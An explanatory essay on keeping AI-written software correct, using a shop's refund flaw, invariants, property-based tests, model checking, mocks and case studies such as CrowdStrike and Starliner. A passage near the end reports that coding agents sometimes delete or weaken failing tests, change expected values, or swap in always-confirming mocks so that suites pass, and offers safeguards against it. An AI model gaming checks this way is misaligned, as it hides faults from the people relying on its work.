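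*From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) argues that generated code does not automatically respect hidden design decisions or long-standing reasons for a design. An agent can therefore undo an old decision without anyone noticing, just as it can make a new one. If the shop's queue had been built without retries because some tasks moved money, an agent asked to make photograph resizing more reliable could have added retries without knowing that anyone had objected to them.

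One possible remedy is for the agent to end each change with a list of the choices that would affect later work, including new libraries, data stores, retry rules and assumptions about other parts. A person could then decide which ones to record, giving the most attention to those that are both uncertain and hard to reverse, as Van Heesch and colleagues' participants suggest. None of these studies measured whether such a list works, and an agent may omit the assumption that causes trouble. For Change 1, though, even a line such as "assumes that repeating a task does no harm" would have given the reviewer something to question.

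## Stating invariants and checking them

Under ADR 4, every queued task must be safe to repeat, but somebody still has to find that rule and realise that it applies to refunds. A rule protects more reliably if it is precise enough for a program to check. Invariants, the properties that must hold in every state a system can reach, can be this precise.

### From the whole system to a single step

A state is a snapshot of everything the rule depends on. For refunds, that means how much the customer has paid, what the shop's database has recorded and how much the provider has sent back. A step is any event that takes the system from one state to the next, such as a click, a retry or a lost reply.

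The standard way to prove that a property *I* is an invariant is to show two things:

1. *I* holds in every state in which the system can start.
2. If *I* holds before a permitted step, it also holds after that step.

If both are true, *I* holds at the start, so it holds after the first step, then after the second, and so on for as long as the system runs. This reasoning is mathematical induction, and computer scientists call a property that meets both conditions an inductive invariant.

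Nobody could examine every sequence in which customers pay, staff click and replies go missing, but the proof needs just one argument for each kind of step, and the shop has only a handful of kinds. This suits per-step review because the reviewer of Change 3 would just have to check whether the steps it adds or alters can break the rule, without remembering how the whole program works. However, the proof covers only the stated property. Proving that the shop never refunds too much doesn't show whether one customer can read another's orders.

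The permitted steps also have to include things going wrong, such as a slow reply from the provider. If a developer lists only prompt replies, the original refund code passes the check.

### A rule about the wrong number

Suppose the developer writes down "recorded refunds never exceed payments". It sounds like the right rule, and a program can easily check it. These are the amounts for the jacket, in pounds:

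| Moment | Customer paid | Refunds recorded | Money sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the purchase | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first lost reply | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| After the second | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| After the fourth | 40 | 0 | 160 |

The rule compares the first two amounts, and 0 is less than 40 in every row, so the rule holds even while 160 pounds leaves the account. The rule must instead require that the money sent never exceeds the money received. That rule is broken at the second lost reply.

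The shop can't check the better rule from its own database, because after a lost reply it doesn't know how much money the provider has sent. It needs a known number that is never lower than the amount sent.

### The repaired refund

The shop can get that number by reserving each refund before paying it:

1. When a staff member approves a refund, the shop saves a reservation with a unique key and an amount. It does this only if all the reservations for that order, including the new one, add up to no more than the customer paid.
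2. The queue sends the key and the amount to the provider.
3. If the provider has not paid that key before, it pays the amount and remembers the key. If it has, it returns the earlier result and pays nothing.
4. When the confirmation arrives, the shop marks the reservation as paid.

Every retry uses the same key, the reference number from the amended specification. Programmers call a request idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

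The design maintains two rules for each order. Every key that the provider has paid is one that the shop reserved, for the same amount. And the reservations add up to no more than the customer paid. Paid keys are therefore a subset of reserved keys, and since no amount is negative:

**money sent ≤ money reserved ≤ money received**

The proof goes through the steps one at a time:

| Start or step | What changes | Why both rules hold |
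|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | There are no keys, and every total is zero. |
| The customer pays | Money received goes up | The limit on reservations only rises. |
| A staff member approves a refund | Money reserved goes up | The shop makes the reservation only if it fits under the limit. |
| The provider receives a new key | Money sent goes up | The shop sends only reserved keys, with their reserved amounts. |
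| The provider receives an old key | Nothing | The provider does not pay again. |
| A reply goes missing, or the queue retries | None of the totals | Neither event creates a key or pays one. |
| A confirmation arrives | The reservation's status | The key and the amount stay the same. |

For the jacket refund, the shop reserves 40 pounds under one key. The provider pays on the first attempt and returns that result on the three retries, so only 40 pounds leaves the account. Without the limit, a staff member who approved the refund twice would create two keys and send 80 pounds. The limit alone would not be enough, because the provider would pay again on each retry.

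The proof also needs the reservations in the middle. The rule "money sent never exceeds money received" still holds if the customer has paid 40 pounds, the provider has sent 40 back and a second refund of 40 is waiting in the queue, but the next step breaks it. The repaired shop can never reach that state because it would have rejected the second reservation, but the developer has to include that fact in the invariant to use it in the proof. It is common for a property to be true in every reachable state and still be too weak to prove by itself.

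Several assumptions remain. The shop has to check the limit and save the reservation as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two colleagues could approve refunds at the same moment without either check counting the other refund. The provider has to keep each key for as long as the queue might send it. If it deletes keys after a day, a later retry pays the refund again. The table also leaves out refunds that staff issue through the provider's own website.

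The invariant is just as useful for checking later changes. Some refunds will fail, and someone may ask an agent to delete any reservation that has gone unconfirmed for an hour so that staff can try again. The diff would look like routine cleanup, but if the provider paid and its reply was lost, deleting the reservation leaves a paid key that is no longer reserved, which breaks the first rule. Staff could then approve the refund again under a new key and send another 40 pounds. A reviewer can find this fault by checking one step against one rule. A safe version would delete the reservation only after establishing that the provider has not paid the key and never will.

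An invariant rules out bad states but doesn't guarantee that anything good will happen. A shop that never refunds anyone satisfies both rules, so the specification needs a separate requirement that every approved refund eventually reaches the customer or gets a staff member's attention.

### Four ways to check a rule

A proof on paper covers the design as the developer understands it. Programs can check the rule as well, at different times and with different gaps:

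| Check | What it examines | Refund example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion or database constraint | Real operations, as they happen | The database rejects a reservation above the amount paid. | It covers only what the program or database can see. |
| Property-based test | Many generated cases | The test tries random sequences of approvals, retries and lost replies. | It can miss a rare sequence. |
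| Model checking | Every state of a simplified design | The checker tries every order of events for one small purchase. | The code may not match the design. |
| Import rule | The source code after each change | Only the refund module may use the provider's library. | It doesn't test what the code does. |

### Assertions and database constraints

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. The shop's payment function could assert that a key has a reservation before sending it, but another function that contacts the provider directly would skip the assertion. A database constraint is harder to bypass because the database applies it to every write from any program.

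The shop could have the database enforce that every key is unique and that an order's reserved total never exceeds the amount paid. In most databases, a simple constraint can compare only values in the same row, so the order's row would have to store both totals. This also helps when two approvals arrive at once, because both must update that row and the database can make the second wait for the first.

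*When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) argues for putting such rules in the database because AI agents increasingly write code that runs once and then disappears, along with any checks inside it. The paper tested whether language models would add the checks themselves, using six constraints that the researchers had selected. When the prompt did not state the constraints, the models' database commands included no checks in any of 60 trials, not even for duplicate identifiers. In several cases the model warned about the danger but still left out the check.

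Stating the constraints in the prompt did not reliably produce correct checks either, and it made the code much longer. For one constraint, the commands averaged 153 words when the prompt included the constraints and 16 when it did not. Declaring the constraint once in the database is simpler than relying on every agent to write the check correctly.

However, no constraint in the shop's database can count money at the provider, so the repaired design has the provider check the keys.

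### Property-based tests

Unlike an ordinary test, which uses an example that somebody chose, a property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs. It needs a generator, which produces valid inputs, and an oracle, which checks whether each result obeys the rule. Hypothesis, a library for Python, tries 100 inputs by default. When one fails, Hypothesis searches for a smaller input that still fails, so the developer has less to read.

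For the shop, a generator could produce random sequences of purchases, approvals, lost replies and retries. The test would run each sequence against the refund code, with a stand-in for the provider that adds up the money it sends. After every event, the oracle would check that money sent does not exceed money received. With the original code, a short failing sequence would explain the flaw: the customer pays, a staff member approves a refund, the reply is lost and the queue retries.

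Agents can now write such tests and find real faults with them. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on ten widely used programs, including databases and compilers. One was cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day, starting on Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules, generated random schedules and compared the model's output with cronie's. Cronie listed a run at midnight on a Monday, which the manual rules out.

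The researchers filed 180 bug reports, with strong results for mature software. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers have confirmed 65 and rejected three, and most of the others still await a reply. But many failed tests are false alarms, so a team has to allow time to sort through them. Two researchers examined a random sample of 30 distinct failures and judged only nine to be real faults, which suggests that between 17% and 48% of distinct failures are real.

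*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many faults such tests miss by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. Each bug broke a documented rule without failing the library's own tests. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of them on average. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% when told to use Hypothesis and write several tests, each covering one documented invariant. When given an open-ended request for a failing test, it found 39.3%, because it usually stopped after exposing one bug.

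In a further experiment, Opus 4.8 did just as well with a shorter prompt that included instructions to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documented specification, but left out the list of property types to look for. Weaker models gained more from the list. Jing and colleagues think the instruction to cover everything made the main difference for Opus 4.8, though they did not test it separately from Hypothesis. Asking an agent to "test every rule in the refund specification" is therefore likely to work better than asking it to find a bug.

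Opus 4.8 found 88% of the easiest planted bugs and 76% of the hardest, which involved several functions or a sequence of calls. The hardest bugs most resemble whole-system flaws, but all the bugs were within a single library, and the benchmark excluded any that depended on files, networks or clocks. It would have excluded the repeated refund unless the provider was simulated.

When the property-based tests missed a bug, the cause was often the input generator. In 31% of the failures the researchers sampled, the agent had set Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug. In another 31%, it had chosen too narrow a range of values. The same could easily happen with refunds. An agent might treat a lost reply as an invalid case and exclude it, and the original code would then pass thousands of generated tests.

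### Model checking

A model checker examines every state a design can reach, rather than choosing cases at random. The developer describes the design as a small set of states and steps, and writes down the invariant. The checker starts from each initial state, takes every permitted step, and repeats this from each state it reaches until it finds no new ones. If the invariant fails in any state, the checker reports the steps that led to that state.

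A model of the shop could contain one 40-pound order, one refund and a queue that makes up to four attempts, with any reply able to go missing. The checker would find a sequence in which the provider pays the refund, the reply goes missing, and the provider pays again when the queue retries. In a model of the repaired design, it would find no state that breaks the rule. The search would take moments because the model is so small. Adding orders and events multiplies the number of states, so developers usually check a few of each and hope that any fault would show up at that size.

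Amazon Web Services has used TLA+, a language for describing systems in this way, since 2011. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), Newcombe, Rath and colleagues describe a design fault that could have lost data in DynamoDB, the company's database service. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the fault, and the shortest sequence of events that exposed it had 35 steps. Few people would think of such a sequence, and random tests would be unlikely to generate it.

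*Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that teams at the company now also use P, a language that describes a system as state machines exchanging messages. Many of its programmers find P more familiar than TLA+. An associated tool compares logs from the running system with the P model. This addresses the main weakness of model checking, which is that a correct model offers little protection if the code does something else. The company also uses lighter methods, including property-based tests and deliberately injected faults. In both papers, Amazon engineers describe their own employer's methods, and neither paper compares AI-written code with and without a formal model.

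For a small shop, a model of the refund process is probably worthwhile only because an agent can draft it with little effort from the developer. The developer would still have to check that the model includes lost replies and that its invariant is about money sent.

### Import rules

The proof about refunds assumed that the shop sends only reserved keys. An agent could break that assumption by adding a "goodwill payment" feature that contacts the provider directly. A rule that only the refund module may import the provider's library guards against this. A short program that needs no refund logic can check the import statements after every change and reject violations.

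OpenAI applied this method to a whole internal product, described in *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). Agents wrote all the code, about a million lines in five months. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agents. People could review changes but did not have to. The team divided each area of the product into six layers, from basic data types up to the user interface, and allowed dependencies between layers in only one direction. Shared services such as login had to enter through a single interface. Automatic checks, also written by the agents, rejected code that broke these rules.

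A rule like this makes a global property checkable locally. In the earlier circular chain of A, B and C, the change that closed the loop looked harmless. If A, B and C are in different layers and every dependency must point the same way, no chain that leaves a layer can return to it. Checking each import separately is therefore enough to rule out loops between layers, though loops inside a layer need another check.

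The team also wrote the error messages to explain to agents how to fix each violation. When written guidance did not work, the engineers turned it into a check. Even with these checks, agents copied poor patterns from existing code, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. It then wrote down more of its preferences as rules and had agents regularly look for violations.

Lopopolo estimates that the product took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. This is the company's estimate about its own tool, with no comparison group, and it doesn't show how much the import rules contributed. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well the structure of such a system will hold up over years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, argues that controls of this sort "can only go so far" and should direct people's attention to where it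 matters most.

### Rules that were false from the start

A codebase also moves from state to state, with each commit as a step, so a dependency rule can be an invariant of the code, and the same two conditions apply. The first condition often fails. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian turned 184 dependency rules from context files into automatic checks. They confirmed that 33 of the rules, or 18%, were already broken the day they were written. The true number is probably higher, because a closer look at 40 rules that had passed found violations of five.

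In 26 of the 33 cases, all the imports that broke the rule were older than the project's first context file. Many of these rules seem to describe the design a team wanted. One project banned a library that its business code already imported in 107 places, so an agent working there reads a ban in its instructions that the existing code contradicts.

The team would find the problem by running a check on the day it writes the rule. It might not have time to fix 107 imports, but it could list them as known exceptions and reject any new violations. The invariant that no import outside the list breaks the rule would then be true from the start. As developers fix old imports, they can shorten the list.

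It is not yet known whether agents break such rules more often than people. Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 commits that could have broken a rule and confirmed 14 that did. Five were among the 1,728 commits with signs of agent use (0.29%), and nine were among the other 5,752 (0.16%). With so few breaks, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21). They estimate that a firm answer would take about 54,000 commits.

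Many rules are also hard to turn into checks. Of 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule, only 176 were specific enough to test. A program can't check a rule like "The interface must not touch the core" until somebody specifies which folders belong to each.

### What extra constraints do to the code

Giving an agent more rules can make the rest of its work worse. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which added structural constraints cut the share of tests passed by 27 percentage points. The benchmark's own paper, *Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026), gives the drop as 30 points. In the study, agents built the server side of a web application in 80 versions, all of which had to answer the same requests in the same way. The simplest prescribed only the web framework, and others also required a layered architecture, a particular database or a particular library for using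 it.

The more capable combinations of model and agent software lost those 30 points between the simplest and the most constrained versions. Even the best of them on the most constrained versions passed 78.6% of individual checks but only 8.3% of complete test suites. The requirements were far from equally costly:

| Added requirement | Average change in checks passed |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database | −19.3 points |
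| SQLite database | −14.3 points |
| Layered architecture | −9.1 points |
| Library for using the database | About −1 point |

The largest losses came from requiring a database, which is more an extra task than a rule. An agent that can store data in any form has fewer ways to fail. The nine-point loss from requiring a layered architecture is therefore better evidence about invariants like OpenAI's.

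Agents rarely failed by breaking the structural rules. For one model, Dente and colleagues examined 194 failed runs and attributed only 1% to a broken constraint. In about 71%, the server started but gave wrong answers. A team that checks only structure could accept a well-layered program that doesn't work, so it needs to test behaviour too. Necessary rules are still worth stating, since a shop that needs a database will need one whether or not the prompt mentions it. The models tested date from around the time of GPT-5.2, and newer ones may lose less performance.

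Some evidence suggests that running rules as programs works better than describing them in text. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* cites a study called CodeSpec, in which a model passed 71.8% of complex tasks when it had architectural rules as programs and 43.8% when it had them as text. The programs gave feedback while the model was working, so some of the gain may come from the chance to correct mistakes, which is a large part of the reason for having a check in practice.

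### Rules that nobody states

All of these methods depend on somebody stating the right rule. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a function for sorting numbers returns them in order. A faulty function that drops some of the numbers and sorts the rest passes every time. To catch the fault, the test must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

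The lower failure rate on invariant tests in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment suggests that prompting people to think about invariants helps them find some. Agents can also look for invariants, but they mostly find rules that somebody has already written down. In the study of ten programs, 78% of the agent's tests checked properties stated in documentation. The shop had no document that limited refunds, so an agent might have missed that rule.

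When nobody has stated a rule to check, a test can sometimes compare two runs instead. For example, it could process the same refund twice, once with the reply arriving promptly and once with it lost, and require the provider to send the same amount in both runs. This would expose the repeated payment even if nobody had worked out how money sent should relate to money received, though somebody would still have to think of testing a lost reply.

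The repaired shop has the same weakness. Suppose some customers' cards have expired, so a change lets staff type in a different card number for a refund. A staff member mistypes a digit, and the 40 pounds goes to a stranger. The key is reserved, the provider pays the refund once, and money sent equals money received. Every check passes because nobody wrote down that a refund must go to the person who paid.

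## Testing the parts together and the system as a whole

Whoever writes a test of the running system can pick one situation and decide what should happen in it, without needing a general rule. For example, a customer who returns a £40 jacket should get £40 back on the card they used to buy it. The flaws the test can find depend on the situation chosen and on which parts of the system actually run during the test.

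### Five tests of the original refund

Suppose the shop's developer writes five tests after Change 3, before anyone has repaired the refund:

| Test | What really runs | What stands in for the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test of the queue | The queue | A trivial task that times out twice and then succeeds | Pass |
| Unit test of the refund function | The refund function | A mock provider that confirms at once, and a mock database | Pass |
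| Integration test | The queue, the refund function and the database | The same mock provider | Pass |
| Ordinary end-to-end test | The whole shop and the provider's test service | Nothing | Pass |
| End-to-end test with lost replies | The same, plus a relay that withholds replies | Nothing | Fail |

The queue's unit test confirms that the trivial task ran three times, as intended. In the refund function's unit test, the function sends a payment request to the mock provider, the mock confirms the payment, and the test finds one request and one record. Both tests are correct, but neither covers a retried payment.

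The integration test sends a refund through the queue, but the mock provider still confirms at once, so the queue doesn't retry. The ordinary end-to-end test opens the shop in a browser, presses the refund button, and then checks how much money was sent according to the provider's test service (a copy of the provider's system that moves no real money). The amount is 40 pounds, and the test passes.

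The last test makes the provider's reply disappear after the payment:

1. The test creates a 40-pound order and presses the refund button.
2. The shop's request goes to a relay, a small program between the shop and the provider, which passes it on.
3. The provider pays and replies.
4. The relay holds the reply until the shop's time limit runs out, and does the same for every retry.
5. The test asks the provider how much it sent in total and compares the answer with 40 pounds.

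The provider reports 160 pounds. Step 5 has to query the provider because the shop's database shows no refund. A test that checked only the database would also fail, but the failure would suggest that a refund was missing, and the developer might respond by adding more retries.

### What a mock leaves out

Hora and Robbes (2026) explain in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that a mock simulates something that is awkward to include in a test, such as a database or an outside service, and makes the test fast and repeatable. But a passing test is only reassuring if the mock behaves like the real component, which may change later while the mock stays the same.

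Even a developer who has thought about timeouts can miss the refund flaw. Suppose they set the mock provider to time out on the first attempt and confirm on the second. The queue retries, the function records one refund, and the test passes. Because the mock sends no money, the test can't distinguish a payment that never happened from one that went through but whose reply was lost. The developer has assumed, in both the shop and its test, that a timeout means the provider did nothing.

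In testing, a fake is a stand-in with a simplified but working version of the real behaviour. A fake payment provider could keep a list of payments and fail to send its reply after adding one. The test would add up the list after the first retry and find 80 pounds. It would run in a fraction of a second and need no outside service.

The fake is still based on somebody's guess about how the provider behaves. If the fake keeps refund keys forever but the real provider deletes them after a day, the test won't catch a late retry that issues the refund twice. Running the same few checks against both the fake and the provider's test service would reveal many such differences, although a check for this one would have to wait more than a day before retrying.

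Replacing a mock with the real component is sometimes easier than it used to be. The temporary copies in Hartman's Consort are quick to make for a database of any size because each copy shares the original's storage until one of them changes. Hartman argues that such copies reveal faults that mocks and invented data can't, but the evidence comes from a paper still under review.

### Choosing which failures to test

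Each test covers one path through the system, and there are far too many paths to test them all. Repeating an ordinary test is also unlikely to trigger a rare failure. If one reply in 10,000 goes missing, running the ordinary refund test 100 times gives only about a 1% chance of losing a reply, so the test has to cause the loss deliberately.

The boundaries between parts are a good place to start testing. A refund crosses at least four: browser to shop, shop to queue, refund function to provider, and refund function to database. At each one, the request may never arrive or may arrive twice, or the reply may be lost after the work is done or come too late.

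Testing one failure at a time takes 16 tests (four boundaries with four failures each). Testing every combination takes 625, because each boundary has five possible outcomes, including working normally. A small team might write the 16, or only those where a dropped or repeated action would lose money or data, and accept that it could miss a fault that appears only when two failures happen at once.

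Some whole-system flaws don't show up in any test of behaviour. For example, a program with circular dependencies can give the right answer every time. Tests can also be wrong. If a shop's policy is to refund in store credit, a test that checks for a refund of 40 pounds to the customer's card will pass when the program breaks that policy.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

Two well-documented failures, both in software that predates coding agents, show how a fault at a boundary can get through a lot of testing. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs a sensor on customers' computers. Part of the sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash takes down the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, an update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

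CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition of a type of detection rule and the sensor's code. The definition listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. The company had added this type in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. It sends the rules themselves to customers separately, in files that the sensor reads without any change to its code.

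The mismatch survived for five months because every rule so far had a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read that field. Each layer of checking missed the problem for its own reason:

| Check | Why it passed |
|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases | Somebody had written the test rules by hand, with a wildcard in field 21. |
| Stress test | Its rule matched any possible value. |
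| First rules sent to customers | They had a wildcard in field 21 too. |
| Validation of each new rule file | The validator compared the rules with the definition, which said 21 fields. |

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in field 21. The sensor looked for a twenty-first value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed.

CrowdStrike says its tests did not include a rule with a non-wildcard value in field 21. Such a test would have exposed the fault only if it ran the rule through the real sensor, with the 20 values that the sensor's own code supplied. The rule would have passed a test that used only the validator, as it did on the day of the incident.

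A simpler check that compared the two numbers while the sensor was being built would also have found the mismatch, without running any rule. CrowdStrike wrote this check on the day of the outage. It has since added tests that use a specific value in every field of every rule type, and it now releases new rules in stages so that a bad one reaches fewer machines.

CrowdStrike also puts each new Windows version of the sensor through its own stress tests, with deliberately injected faults, and then through Microsoft's certification. The certification tests use the latest rule files at the time, so they could not cover the sensor running with a rule written months later. The same problem affects any system whose parts change on different schedules. When one part changes, the team has to test the combination again, even if the other parts' code has not changed.

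### A space flight tested in segments

In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule towards the International Space Station without a crew. The capsule took its mission time from the rocket, but a coding error made it read the rocket's clock hours too early, before the final countdown had set the correct launch time. After separating from the rocket, the capsule was supposed to fire its engines to reach a stable orbit. It didn't fire them because, according to its clock, that moment had passed many hours earlier. Ground controllers sent the commands by hand, but the capsule used too much fuel in the process to reach the station.

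Boeing and the rocket's maker, United Launch Alliance, had simulated the launch together. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports that these simulations ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, before the engine firing due around half an hour after liftoff. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said that running the test "for a number of minutes longer" would have uncovered the error.

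Boeing had split the mission into segments because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. That is a reasonable way to save time, but it creates a boundary between each segment and the next. A test that starts after separation needs a starting time for the capsule's clock. If the testers supply the correct time, the test can't reveal that the rocket would have supplied a wrong one. Boeing would have caught this error in far less than 25 hours by overlapping the segments, so that each joint test continued until the capsule had acted on what it received.

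Because of the timer problem, Boeing and NASA checked other phases of the flight while the capsule was still in orbit, and they found a second error. Before re-entry, the capsule drops its service module, which then fires its own thrusters to move away. The module's controller needs one map of its thrusters while the two are joined and another after they separate. Boeing had installed only the first, so the module could have hit the capsule and damaged its heat shield, but controllers sent up a correction in time.

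The qualification test of this software missed this error because Boeing used an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, while the real controller was in New Mexico for an engine test. The emulator also had the wrong thruster map. Boeing should have run the separation sequence with the real controller before the flight. It did so during the flight, once the hardware was back in the laboratory, and confirmed the fault.

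NASA announced 80 recommendations at the end of the joint investigation. According to ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020), 21 of them were about testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight with as much real flight hardware as possible.

Engineers could have identified the missing tests without guessing the particular faults in advance, because a list of the points where one part hands something to another would have included both the sensor's input fields and the rocket's clock. Still, as Mulholland also pointed out, a missing test is easy to name once the fault is known.

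### Mocks in tests that agents write

AI agents write many tests, and they seem to use mocks somewhat more often than people do. Hora and Robbes examined about 1.25 million commits made in 2025 across 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They counted a commit as an agent's if it named an agent, such as Claude Code or GitHub Copilot, as an author or co-author.

| What they measured | Agent commits | Other commits |
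|---|---|---|
| Commits that add or change tests | 23% | 13% |
| Test commits that add mocks | 36% | 26% |
| The same, in projects with at least 50 agent commits (median) | 36% | 28% |
| The same, in projects with 10 to 49 agent commits (median) | 27% | 24% |

The last two rows are the fairest because they compare agents with other authors in the same project. The difference was statistically significant but small in projects with many agent commits, and Hora and Robbes call it negligible in those with fewer. So the overall gap of ten percentage points partly reflects which projects use agents most.

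Adding a mock is not a fault in itself, and the study didn't check whether each mock replaced something the test should have run for real. It found mocks by searching names in the code for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake", so a fake provider that kept a full list of payments would count the same as one that approved every payment. Some of the "other" commits probably also contain AI-written code that the developer didn't credit to the agent.

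The paper recommends putting guidance on mocking in the context file. For the shop, that could be a line such as "Tests of refunds must use the fake provider in `tests/provider`, never a mock that always confirms." Agents tend to follow specific instructions like this one.

### Tests that agents weaken or leave out

An agent told to make all the tests pass can repair the refund so that the failing lost-reply test passes. It can also get a clean result by deleting the test, changing the expected amount from 40 pounds to 160, or replacing the relay with a mock that confirms immediately, but none of these helps the shop.

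Hartman, citing other people's work, reports that agents sometimes disable or delete tests that block their progress, but gives no figure for how often. A team can reduce the risk by keeping the most important tests in files that the agent can run but not edit. A reviewer can also check any change to an existing test against the requirements. For example, if a test's expected refund goes from 40 pounds to 160, somebody should be able to explain why.

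There is better evidence that agents write too few tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, including Hypothesis, the library for property-based testing. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that 38% of the agent's attempts passed hidden tests that the projects' developers had written for these tasks.

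METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, and the agent's own tests were inadequate in all four. One also had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests missed. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a developer to do one of the tasks from scratch. Four attempts is a small sample, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025. Both projects also have unusually strict standards for tests and documentation.

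### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects that scores an agent's patch (its proposed change) by running tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

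Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' benchmark scores were about 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores from maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

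The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem, some broke other code, and some had poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that fewer patches failed the tests and more had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reduced the quality problems. GPT-5 wrote noticeably lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

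The patches that broke other code matter most for whole-system flaws, because tests written for one problem often don't run the code that the patch damages. But most of these changes were small (the human solutions in the sample averaged about 17 lines), which leaves less room for flaws that build up over many changes.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, which human developers usually get, and that better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and METR had told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The gap seemed to be growing by about ten points a year, but the evidence for that trend was weak. When METR included only the leading model at each point in time, the estimate fell to about four points a year and was not statistically significant.

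Some newer models still have this problem. Hyrax (2026) describes FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June 2026. More than 20 open-source maintainers turned their own standards for merging code into detailed criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the hardest part of the benchmark, at 13.4%. That part was designed to be hard, so the score is weak evidence of how models handle everyday changes.

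### One misunderstanding in all three places

All of these tests came from someone other than the agent that wrote the code. Tests are no longer independent in this way when one agent drafts the specification and writes both the code and the tests.

Suppose the shop's owner tells an agent, "Customers can return goods within 30 days." The owner means 30 days from delivery, but the agent takes it to mean 30 days from the order. The mistake then spreads:

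1. **Specification:** "WHEN a customer asks to return goods more than 30 days after ordering them, THE SYSTEM SHALL refuse."
2. **Code:** The program subtracts the order date from today's date and refuses if the result is above 30.
3. **Tests:** The shop accepts a return 29 days after the order and refuses one 31 days after it.

The code matches the specification, and the tests pass. An end-to-end test would also pass, because the agent would choose the test dates based on the same reading.

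The same thing happened at CrowdStrike without any AI. The tool for writing detection rules and the validator both took the number of fields from the same definition file, so the validator did not check that number independently.

A common answer is that people should write, or at least approve, the acceptance criteria. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a developer can now draft a specification in minutes by talking with the agent that will implement it. The agent's interpretation of the request can therefore shape the specification before anyone else sees it.

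Approval works only if the person notices the difference. A busy owner could easily approve "30 days after ordering" because it sounds like what they said. A worked example is harder to misread. The owner might write, "Ordered on 1 March, delivered on 11 March, return requested on 5 April: accept." That request comes 25 days after delivery but 35 days after the order, so the agent's code refuses it and the test fails. The owner can write such an example without reading any code, and only has to know how the shop should treat its customers.

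An agent can help by looking for examples where two readings of a rule give different answers and asking the owner to decide. Having a different model write the tests may also help, but only to the extent that the two models misread different things. Some projects already have an independent source of correct answers. For example, agents built Bun (a program that runs JavaScript) and a C compiler against system-wide test suites. A new shop has no such source, so its owner has to supply the examples.

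### False alarms

Tests of a whole system also tend to be less reliable than unit tests. A test may fail because a server was slow, an outside service was down or an earlier test left data behind, even though the code is fine. Programmers call such tests flaky. Hora and Robbes mention earlier studies that found flaky tests among those written by language models.

Small error rates add up quickly. If a team has 200 tests and each fails falsely in 0.5% of runs, independently of the others, the chance that no test fails falsely in a given run is 0.995^200, or about 37%. So about 63% of runs have at least one false failure.

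Suppose that 5 of every 100 changes contain a real fault and that the tests always catch it. Of the other 95 changes, about 60 fail by mistake. Only 5 of the roughly 65 failed runs, or 1 in 13, come from a real fault. After a few weeks, people will probably start to ignore failures. An agent may do worse and "fix" working code or loosen a correct test.

Many teams automatically rerun a failed test and report it only if it fails again. With the same numbers, false alarms fall from 63% of runs to about 0.5%. But some real faults are intermittent too. If a timing fault makes a test fail in one run out of ten, the rerun cuts the chance of reporting it from 10% to 1%. A team that uses reruns should therefore record the first failures and look into tests that fail repeatedly.

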